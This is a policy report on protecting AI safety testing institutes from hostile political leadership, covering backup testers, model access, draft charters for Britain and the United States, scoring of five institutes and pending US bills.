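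California also had to pass a bill to let the state accept recommendations from medical societies instead of relying only on the federal committee, according to Pharmacy Times' *West Coast Health Alliance sets clinical priorities amid vaccine guidance shifts*. The state health department has since adopted the schedule of the American Academy of Pediatrics (CDPH, 2026). Laws that rely on an AI safety institute's findings, such as rules on which models hospitals may buy, should likewise name another tester whose findings count if the institute stops publishing.

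The alliances could not replace federal money. KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* warned that people in states that had not acted could lose their guarantee of free vaccines, because federal rules tie free vaccination to the CDC's recommendations. The insurers' trade association promised that its members would keep paying for vaccines at least through 2026. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, said the administration was cutting funds for state vaccine programmes, so the backup was losing money for the same reason as the federal system.

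State vaccine recommendations also split largely along party lines. By January 2026, every state with a Democratic governor had departed from the federal childhood schedule, but only four with Republican governors had, according to KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026).

Outside experts could review vaccines on a small budget because decades of trials and safety studies had already been published. Independent SAGE was cheap to run because the government published daily figures, and Ontario's volunteers could use the ministry's portal. An unreleased AI model has no comparable public record.

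### A technical office for the legislature

Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office wrote about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could contradict a president. In 1984 it published a paper concluding that a near-perfect missile defence in space, a favourite project of President Reagan's, was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn. OTA asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it.

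Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when a new Republican majority that had promised to cut the legislature's spending ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year. Critics also thought OTA's reports arrived too late to affect votes and overlapped with the work of other congressional agencies. Congress never repealed the act that founded OTA, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or funding.

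A legislative office is a good backup if the president is hostile to the institute, but it offers little protection against a hostile Congress. The institute and its backup would fail together only if both branches turned against them. A legislative office helps less in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, where the government normally controls a majority in parliament. There the office would need a board divided equally between government and opposition, and several years of funding in advance.

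Asterisk favours reviving or replacing OTA and cites bipartisan support, including a bill by Senators Ben Ray Luján (Democrat) and Thom Tillis (Republican). But OTA was a research office that convened panels and commissioned studies, and it had no laboratory. Its board could subpoena documents, but documents about a model do not show what it can do. A modern version would need at least a few testers, secure computers and an agreement with each developer.

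### States, regions and foreign institutes

State governments do not answer to the president. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. These reports could alert a state to a dangerous failure even if the federal government kept quiet about it, but they arrive after the harm has begun and do not let the state test AI systems.

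Asterisk also proposes a federally funded network of technical experts, based at the FTC, to help state attorneys general. The FTC is a poor place for it after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president can now dismiss the commissioners at will. States could instead pay for a joint testing team, modeled on the West Coast alliance. The states would still be vulnerable, since the administration has tried to override state AI laws, partly by attaching conditions to infrastructure money.

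The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and fine developers that refuse. These powers apply to models on the European market, so a developer can avoid them by not selling a model there, and they may not cover unreleased models.

Other countries' AI safety institutes already have the skills to provide backup testing. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and it later dropped "safety" from its name. Its first joint exercise tested a Meta model that anyone could download. The British and American institutes went further by jointly testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. If American officials had suppressed that evaluation, the British institute would still have had its own results.

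The most advanced developers are mostly American, and the US government can stop them from sharing a model abroad. A foreign institute also answers to its own ministers, who may not want to offend the US government. Relying on a foreign institute works best for models that both countries have already tested, because neither government can suppress the results alone.

### Universities and independent evaluators

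Universities could host backup testers because they employ computer scientists, have legal protection for academic freedom and last a long time. The executive still has some influence over them, because many depend on government research grants. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard in a dispute over how the university was run. A university that hosts backup testers should therefore pay them from money that no minister controls.

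Independent evaluators are usually nonprofits or small companies that test models under agreements with developers. They can move faster than a university, but their freedom depends on the terms of those agreements. METR, a nonprofit, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and received confidential information about the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. There is no sign that they distorted it, but a developer with that right could prevent publication, so a backup on those terms would be vulnerable to industry capture instead of political capture.

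The executive also controls most security clearances. Without them, outside testers may be unable to see the government's intelligence on how attackers work or its most sensitive AI tests related to biological weapons. They can test hacking, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards reasonably well, but nobody outside the government is likely to replace its classified work.

### Keeping access to models

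Every backup for AI testing depends on access to models before their release and without safeguards. There are three main ways to protect that access.

| Method | What it preserves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several testers | Tests of unreleased models | The developer ends the contracts, or the government forbids access |
| A legal right of access | Tests that a developer would rather refuse | The body that holds the right does not use it |
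| Copies of methods and results | Checks of old findings, and comparable tests of models on sale | It gives no access to new unreleased models |

Contracts with several testers are the quickest form of backup to arrange. Suppose that in a given year each tester has a 20 per cent chance of losing access for its own reasons, such as a funding crisis, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that shuts out every tester at once, such as a government order. The chance that all *n* testers lose access that year is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ.

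| Testers with access | Chance that all lose it in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 5.2% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar numbers. Adding a second tester removes most of the risk, and adding a fourth hardly helps. After two or three, reducing the shared risk is better than adding testers, for example by choosing testers in different countries or under different branches of government.

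Each backup needs its own contract with the developer, because a hostile leadership could end any contract the institute has signed. The contract should take effect automatically if the institute has not begun testing a new model 14 days before its planned release. The developer would then give the backup the same version, with safeguards reduced. A fixed date works better than a clause about political interference, which lawyers could dispute for months.

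Developers have some reason to let a second tester outside the executive examine their models. A government in a quarrel with a company might exaggerate the dangers of the company's model, and the second tester's results would be the company's best defence. But a developer may fear leaks more than it values this protection, and it can refuse to sign a voluntary contract.

A legal right of access removes the need for developers' consent, but someone has to enforce it. If only the institute holds the right, hostile leaders can leave it unused, so the law should let a second body demand access. In the United States, Congress's own agencies may investigate but not enforce the law. Congress could instead require developers to admit a listed evaluator and let state attorneys general ask a court to order access.

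The cheapest protection is to store copies of the institute's test tasks, software and instructions elsewhere, and the institute can start doing this at once. The external auditor who already holds its sealed results could keep the copies too. If the institute closed, another team could run the same tasks on the next model to go on sale and compare the scores. The copies have to stay secret, because a developer that obtained the tasks could train a model to pass them. They also go out of date quickly, so the institute should update them after every evaluation.

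Backup testers also need practice, so that they find any gaps in their stored copies before an emergency. Once a year they should repeat one of the institute's published tests on a commercially available model, using only those copies. If the institute recorded 14 successes in 40 attempts and the backup gets 12, chance can easily explain the difference. If the backup gets none, the copies are probably missing something.

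Nobody should hold spare copies of the models themselves. Stealing a set of test tasks would weaken a few evaluations, but a thief with a copy of a dangerous model could use it indefinitely.

### Confusion, cost and funders

Rival bodies can confuse the public. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, told Clarke that Independent SAGE's name had "almost certainly created confusion". A backup should choose a name that nobody could mistake for the institute's. It should also publish its test conditions beside its results, because two honest teams will often disagree only because one of them switched the safeguards off. Most of the states that left the federal vaccine schedule adopted the pediatricians' schedule instead of writing their own, which limited the confusion. Some disagreement is still useful, as Sweden's government found when it relied on one agency's view.

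Duplication may cost less than it seems. For an institute that spends 80 million a year, a backup with ten testers at 250,000 each and 1.5 million for computing would cost 4 million, or 5 per cent more. The backup could not repeat every evaluation, but it could check the two or three that matter most each year and be ready to do more. CIDRAP recommends regular meetings between vaccine groups to reduce duplication, and AI testers could similarly agree on who covers which risks. Asterisk notes that spreading authority can also slow down a government with good policies. That applies to bodies that can block decisions, and backup testers would only report findings.

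The objection about funders is harder to answer. The Citizens said it had no influence over what Independent SAGE's scientists concluded. But in 2021 it posted a promotional video for Independent SAGE with footage doctored to make the prime minister and his two chief advisers seem to have nothing to say about the pandemic. It removed the video after a backlash. Critics had already called the group partisan. *Normal Island*, an academic study of British public health debate, reports that the *Daily Mail* dismissed the group as a "left wing cabal" the day after it formed. The Labour Party's health spokesman also sometimes appeared at its briefings.

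Independent AI evaluators may be suspected of bias because of their funding. The many that rely on donors worried about AI may hesitate to report that a model is safe, while others that earn fees from developers may hesitate to report that it is dangerous. A government that wants a credible backup should require it to publish its funders, take no more than a quarter of its income from any one of them, and refuse money that depends on a particular result. Four donors with the same opinions could still satisfy the income limit, so the backup should also publish its annual repeat of the institute's tests. If it kept finding more or less danger than the institute under identical conditions, it would then have to explain why.

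## Testing existing institutes and a draft charter against hostile leadership

An institute's founding documents show how easily hostile leaders could disable it, and therefore how soon it might need its backup. They have six main ways to do this: dismissing the head, stopping publication, cutting funding, reassigning staff, narrowing or renaming the mandate, and bypassing the institute in an emergency.

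### Scoring the six moves

For each move, ask the four questions in the table and score each answer.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it? | A political leader, or an official the leader can direct | A leader who must work through a separate body or meet a legal test | Only a legislature, a court or an independent board |
| How long would it take? | Less than a month | A month to a year | More than a year |
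| Would outsiders see it? | Possibly never | They would see it but not the reason | The law requires a public decision or public reasons |
| What would survive? | Nothing, because testing stops | Some testing, but the leader controls who sees the findings | The law ensures that findings still reach somebody the leader does not control |

An institute can score up to 8 for each move and 48 in total. For example, the US AI testing centre scores 2 for dismissal of its head. The commerce secretary can act alone (0) and within days (0). Outsiders would notice the dismissal but might not learn the reason (1), and the staff would carry on under the next head (1).

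The scale is this report's own, and nobody has checked whether it predicts what happens to an institute. It gives every move the same weight, though stopping publication probably does more harm than renaming the institute. It also leaves out what developers might do, so an institute could score well and still lose its access to models. Two people should score an institute separately and compare notes, because many of their disagreements will come from a rule that one of them missed.

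### Where five institutes stand in law

| Institute | Legal basis | Money | Head | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI testing centre | Commerce Department decision, no statute | Up to $10 million in 2026 | The commerce secretary chooses, with no fixed term | By permission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the technology department, no statute | £66 million a year | A civil servant | Frequent, but no duty |
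| EU AI Office | Commission decision of January 2024, with tasks in the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | A Commission official | No general duty to publish evaluations |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Government contributions, set yearly | Chosen through its host, a state research institute | No duty to publish evaluations |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Government decision, no statute of its own | Part of its host agency's budget | Chosen through its host agency | Mostly guidance, no duty to publish evaluations |

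The British institute has more money than the American one but hardly more legal protection. Its staff are civil servants, whom departments must normally appoint on merit after open competition, so it is harder to install a loyalist than to remove a director. In September 2022, for example, a new government forced out the Treasury's most senior official, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in November 2024 to make the institute an arm's-length body by law, but in July 2026 ministers would still say only that they had not ruled out legislation.

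The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission, so the commissioners can give it orders but national governments cannot. Its director can lose the post without having done anything wrong, because EU staff rules let the Commission retire senior officials "in the interests of the service". The AI Act, however, makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the Office.

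Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Both hosts are larger public bodies with their own statutes. A hostile minister would have to work through the host's management. In Japan, the minister can dismiss the head of the host agency only on listed grounds, but these include poor performance. Neither institute's own director has comparable protection.

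### The scores

The brackets give the answers to the four questions in order.

| Move | US | UK | EU | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the head | 2 (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 (1, 0, 1, 1) | 3 (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Stop publication | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Cut the money | 1 (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 (0, 1, 1, 0) | 4 (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 (0, 1, 1, 1) | 3 (0, 1, 1, 1) |
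| Reassign staff | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Narrow or rename | 2 (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 (0, 0, 1, 1) | 6 (2, 1, 2, 1) | 3 (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Bypass in an emergency | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Total out of 48 | 8 | 10 | 19 | 13 | 12 |

All five institutes would be weak against a hostile leadership, and all five are weakest on publication, where none scores more than 1. The 11-point gap between the EU and the US is large enough to be meaningful, since nine of those points come from dismissal, money and the mandate. The differences among Britain, Korea and Japan are too small to rank them. A low score is not a criticism of the present government. The British institute, for example, published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model within six days, even though no law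 required it to.

The US centre scores only 1 on money because Congress set a maximum for its funding but no minimum. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it "up to" $10 million. Renaming is even quicker. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that used to be about artificial intelligence, had its new title by the afternoon after the president's order on vocabulary.

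Korea scores only 3 for its mandate because the AI Basic Act says that the science minister "may" operate the institute. Although the Act names the institute and describes its work, a minister could stop operating it without the National Assembly repealing anything. The Assembly could raise the score by changing "may" to "shall".

The EU scores only 2 for an emergency because the Commission does not have to act on warnings from the AI Act's scientific panel, and nobody has to publish them. The panel has up to 60 independent experts, who may not seek or take instructions from anyone. It can send the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, a "qualified alert" without being asked if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. The Commission also selects the experts, for renewable two-year terms. A duty to publish each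 alert, with the Commission's reply, would raise the score from 2 to 5.

### The bills to put the US centre into law

At least four texts before Congress in 2026 would give the US centre a statutory basis. One, H.R. 9363, has support from both parties. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with four other members, including the Democrat Valerie Foushee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later, as its *Full Committee Markup* records.

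The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name and have the same initials as its second. The main text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), to which the committee added research topics such as AI agents and AI that does AI research.

The bill's best provision would make the centre harder to bypass. The director "shall be included" in any AI policy process that the Executive Office of the President convenes with other agencies, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would probably have given the director a place on the Super Intelligence Force. The bill would also let the centre make agreements for classified evaluations, which it cannot lead under its present mission.

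The rest would leave the centre exposed:

- The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The secretary also appoints the staff.
- Under the heading "optional publication", the director may publish evaluations but never has to.
- Nothing that a company shares with the centre may become public without the company's consent.
- The centre may hire only 15 technical experts under special pay rules.
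- The whole section expires after five years.

The consent rule might be the most damaging, because it is unclear whether it covers the centre's own test results. A developer could argue that it does, since the centre could not have produced them without the developer's model. If a court agreed, companies could veto the release of unfavourable results, and a law meant to strengthen the centre would make it easier for industry to capture. The bill should specify that results the centre produces belong to the centre.

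The bill also lost a publication requirement before the vote. The 16 June draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have required the director to publish the centre's standards and guidelines after consulting AI developers. The substitute, dated six days later, dropped that duty. It also requires the centre to coordinate with the White House science adviser, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA when it defines which AI systems the law covers. Their expertise would be useful, but any of them could press for a definition that excluded an inconvenient model.

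The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it along with another that would have lifted the limit on experts. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right figures. The White House may not object to a larger budget, since its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a January hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

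On the same scale, the bill would raise the centre's score from 8 points to 14. Four of the six extra points come from the mandate, which only Congress could then change. The other two come from the director's right to publish and the place in White House discussions. Brookings asked in 2025 for permanent authority, adequate funding and nonpartisan technical staff. The bill grants authority for five years and leaves funding and staffing to whoever holds office.

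Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a different bill in the Senate in February with members of both parties. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists 17 functions for the centre, from testing methods to a list of occupations that need AI training. A small staff could spend years on these without evaluating a dangerous model. The section that creates the centre sets no rules for choosing or removing its head and doesn't require it to publish evaluations. It also allows only the centre and the company involved to see material that the company labels confidential. That could keep the material from a prying White House, but also from an auditor investigating interference.

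A third proposal, H.R. 8516, would create the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor. A budget dispute could therefore close the centre without anyone repealing the law that created it.

The Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages according to FedScoop, includes a statute for the centre among many other provisions. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Depending on how far the override reached, Congress could strengthen the federal testers while removing some of the state powers that might replace them.

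Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act would create a regulator instead. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give rule-making powers to a new under secretary of commerce, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. This official would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

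The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports, a useful safeguard because copies would exist outside the federal executive. But the under secretary could raise, though not lower, the computing power and spending thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. A hostile official could use this power to exempt a favoured company, but only after public consultation and a delay of at least 180 days.

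The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not become law by then, and can change the text when they do.

### A charter for a parliamentary state

This charter suits a country such as Britain, where the government normally controls parliament and no court will strike down protection from dismissal.

1. **Existence.** The institute is a separate public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and reports its findings. Only an Act may abolish, merge or rename it, or remove a function.
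2. **Instructions.** Ministers may set priorities in writing, and the institute enters each one in a register open to parliament. Nobody may instruct it on methods, findings or reporting. The same rule applies to any body that takes over its work.
3. **Leadership.** The minister, a cross-party committee and the national science academy fill seven board seats in turn, one every 18 months. The board appoints the director for a single seven-year term. Five members may dismiss the director for serious misconduct or incapacity, after notice and a hearing, and a court may keep the director in post during an appeal. The senior career scientist fills any vacancy.
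4. **Resources.** Parliament sets the budget for four years, and only parliament may cut it during that time. The director decides staffing and pay within the budget. The institute keeps a six-month reserve.
5. **Publication.** The institute publishes a summary of each evaluation within 30 days of the end of testing, or on the model's release if that is later, and never after 90 days. A reviewer whom parliament appoints checks every omission.
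6. **Emergencies.** The director has a seat on whatever body coordinates the response. Ministers answer formal recommendations in writing within 24 hours. They may borrow up to half of the testers once in any emergency, for 30 days, and parliament must approve any extension.
7. **Copies and backup.** The institute sends its raw results, dated drafts and test tasks to parliament's auditor after each evaluation. A second tester, with its own budget and its own agreements with developers, takes over if the institute has not begun testing a model 14 days before release. Each year it also retests at least one model that the institute has evaluated, using its own methods.

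### A charter for the United States

An American charter has to work even if the president dismisses the director. It therefore assigns duties to the agency and its career staff, so that those duties continue whoever is in charge.

1. **Existence.** Congress creates an advisory agency outside the Commerce Department. It tests models with the developer's agreement and reports to Congress and the public. It cannot regulate, punish or compel anyone.
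2. **Instructions.** The president and the president's staff may set priorities in writing, with a copy to Congress. They may not instruct the agency on methods, findings or reporting. If a court holds that they may, the agency records each instruction and publishes it with the finding it concerns.
3. **Leadership.** The president appoints the director for six years with the Senate's consent, and may dismiss the director only for neglect or misconduct. The president gives Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The senior career scientist fills any vacancy, and the general law on acting officials does not apply.
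4. **Resources.** Congress provides a minimum sum each year, which remains available until the agency spends it. Nobody may reduce the technical staff or computing capacity without Congress's approval.
5. **Publication.** The agency publishes on the same timetable as the parliamentary institute. If the director misses a deadline, the senior career scientist must publish. Anyone who wants the summary may ask a court to order its release.
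6. **Copies.** On day 10 the agency sends its full results to GAO and to legislators with security clearance.
7. **Emergencies.** The director joins any discussion of AI policy that the White House convenes with other agencies.
8. **Backup.** Congress employs a small team of its own testers, with a separate budget and separate agreements with developers. Each year the team retests at least one model that the agency has evaluated, using its own methods.
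9. **Survival.** If a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force.

The exclusion in the third clause responds to a 2017 dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. When the bureau's head resigned, its statute provided for the deputy director to serve as acting head. President Trump used the general law on vacancies to name his budget director instead, and a federal judge refused to block him. A charter that only names a stand-in could lead to the same dispute.

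The fifth clause relies on the power of American courts to enforce specific legal duties. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a law requires of it, but not to do its job well in general. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it let voters sue for information that a statute entitled them to see. A judge can therefore enforce a duty to "publish the summary by day 30", but not a duty to "promote transparency".

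### Running the six moves against both charters

| Move | Parliamentary charter | What could still happen | US charter | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the head | 7 (2, 1, 2, 2) | Friendly appointees gain a board majority after four and a half years or more | 3 (0, 0, 1, 2) | The president dismisses the director at once |
| Stop publication | 7 (2, 1, 2, 2) | Ministers win a court order on security grounds | 5 (1, 0, 2, 2) | The president classifies the whole summary |
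| Cut the money | 7 (2, 1, 2, 2) | Parliament votes for a smaller budget | 4 (1, 0, 1, 2) | The White House withholds the money and waits for a lawsuit |
| Reassign staff | 5 (1, 0, 2, 2) | Ministers borrow the best testers at the worst time | 4 (1, 0, 1, 2) | Officials put testers on paid leave until they resign |
| Narrow or rename | 7 (2, 1, 2, 2) | The governing party amends the Act | 7 (2, 1, 2, 2) | Congress and the president amend the Act together |
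| Bypass in an emergency | 3 (0, 0, 1, 2) | Leaders decide by telephone | 3 (0, 0, 1, 2) | Leaders decide by telephone |
| Total out of 48 | 36 | | 26 | |

Both totals are too high, because nobody has tried to break either charter. They also depend on the backup having the money and model access it needs. Both charters get 12 points for what survives, so their totals differ only in the points for how easily, how fast and how openly leaders can act.

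The parliamentary charter fails against a government with a safe majority and no fear of embarrassment. Such a government can amend any clause, and in Britain no parliament can bind the next. Under the charter, it must make the changes in a public debate, which will deter only some governments. A second chamber, a coalition partner or a few rebellious backbenchers might protect the institute more than the charter's text.

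Of the threats the charter tries to cover, it is weakest against dismissal in the United States. It scores only 1 for visibility there because the president dismissed inspectors general in 2025 without giving the notice and reasons the law required. The career scientist who takes over might also be dismissed, since the Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress can protect lower officials. A court that lets the president dismiss the director might also let him tell the director what to conclude. The duty to publish each instruction is meant to expose such interference, although he could challenge that duty too.

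Classification is the other serious gap in the American charter. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described the president's authority over secret information as coming from the Constitution. A president could rely on that to classify a whole summary despite the rule on omissions, and judges would be reluctant to overrule him. Legislators with clearance would still have the full report from day 10, unless he withheld it. GAO would also hold a copy, but its head's term ended in December 2025 and the president nominates the successor, so he has some influence over that copy too.

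The rule that money remains available until the agency spends it guards against a recent tactic. In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to reply. The Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion of it frozen. Money without an expiry date would still be available after such a delay, but the institute could lose all its testers before it won a lawsuit to release the funds.

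Leaders can still easily bypass the institute under both charters, because giving it a seat does not stop them from making decisions elsewhere. Its best response is to publish its advice, so that leaders who ignore it do so knowingly and everyone else can see that they did.

The six moves also leave out a director who agrees with the leadership, a danger that no removal rule can address. Such a director could choose easy tests, stop after a few attempts and publish reassuring results on time, and the scorecard would show no problem. The yearly retest is the provision most likely to expose this, because a second team with its own methods would probably find what the easy tests had missed.

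### If a drafter can win only three provisions

Most drafters will have to trade. These three are worth giving up the others for:

1. A duty to publish by a fixed date, with an outside reviewer for omissions. All five existing institutes lack this, and it works without anybody in the government having to be brave.
2. Automatic copies of results, drafts and test tasks to an auditor who answers to the legislature. This costs very little, and ministers who expect to behave well have no strong reason to refuse it.
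3. In a parliamentary state, protection of the director from dismissal, with a narrow definition of misconduct. In the United States, a career scientist as acting head whenever the post is vacant, because protection from dismissal may not survive in court.

The duty to publish by a set date comes first because it binds even a weak director, and without it a protected director can still give in. If developers resist that duty, the drafter can let them influence the date within the 90-day limit, but should not accept a consent rule like the one in H.R. 9363.

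The list leaves out a guaranteed budget, even though the US centre has so little money, because budget guarantees are hard to win and did not stop the CDC from losing staff. A legislature can also increase a budget later, once an institute has published something useful, but it can hardly publish a finding that officials suppressed years earlier. The list omits the emergency seat because leaders can easily evade it. The seat is still worth accepting from a government that offers it without asking for concessions, as the House committee has done.

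### Early signs of capture

An outside observer can notice trouble without secret information. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, so one alone should prompt a question, and two or three within six months should prompt an inquiry.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An acting head stays longer than 90 days | The institute's leadership page | Good candidates earn more at AI companies |
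| Reports on domestic models stop while those on foreign models continue | The list of publications | Developers share unreleased models in confidence |
| Partners publish the work and the institute does not | Companies' announcements | The project really was a joint one |
| Spending falls well below the budget | Reports to the legislature | Hiring is slow |
| Senior testers move to a leader's office | Staff lists and press reports | Leaders want better advice |
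| Ministers cite a finding that nobody can read | Speeches and press conferences | The summary is not due yet |

The US centre shows the first two signs, and the reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House would be another.

The sign about partners needs more careful interpretation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, as the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. The benchmark is useful, but it reveals much less than an evaluation of a named model. It would be worrying if companies' publications gradually replaced the centre's own. Observers will be able to check for this easily using NIST's new platform for grading models, reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley,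 2026). They can count how many results the platform releases on American models and track how soon those results follow each model's release.

Observers should start recording how often the institute publishes while its relations with its government are good. Without figures from a normal year, nobody can show that six months with few or no publications is unusual.
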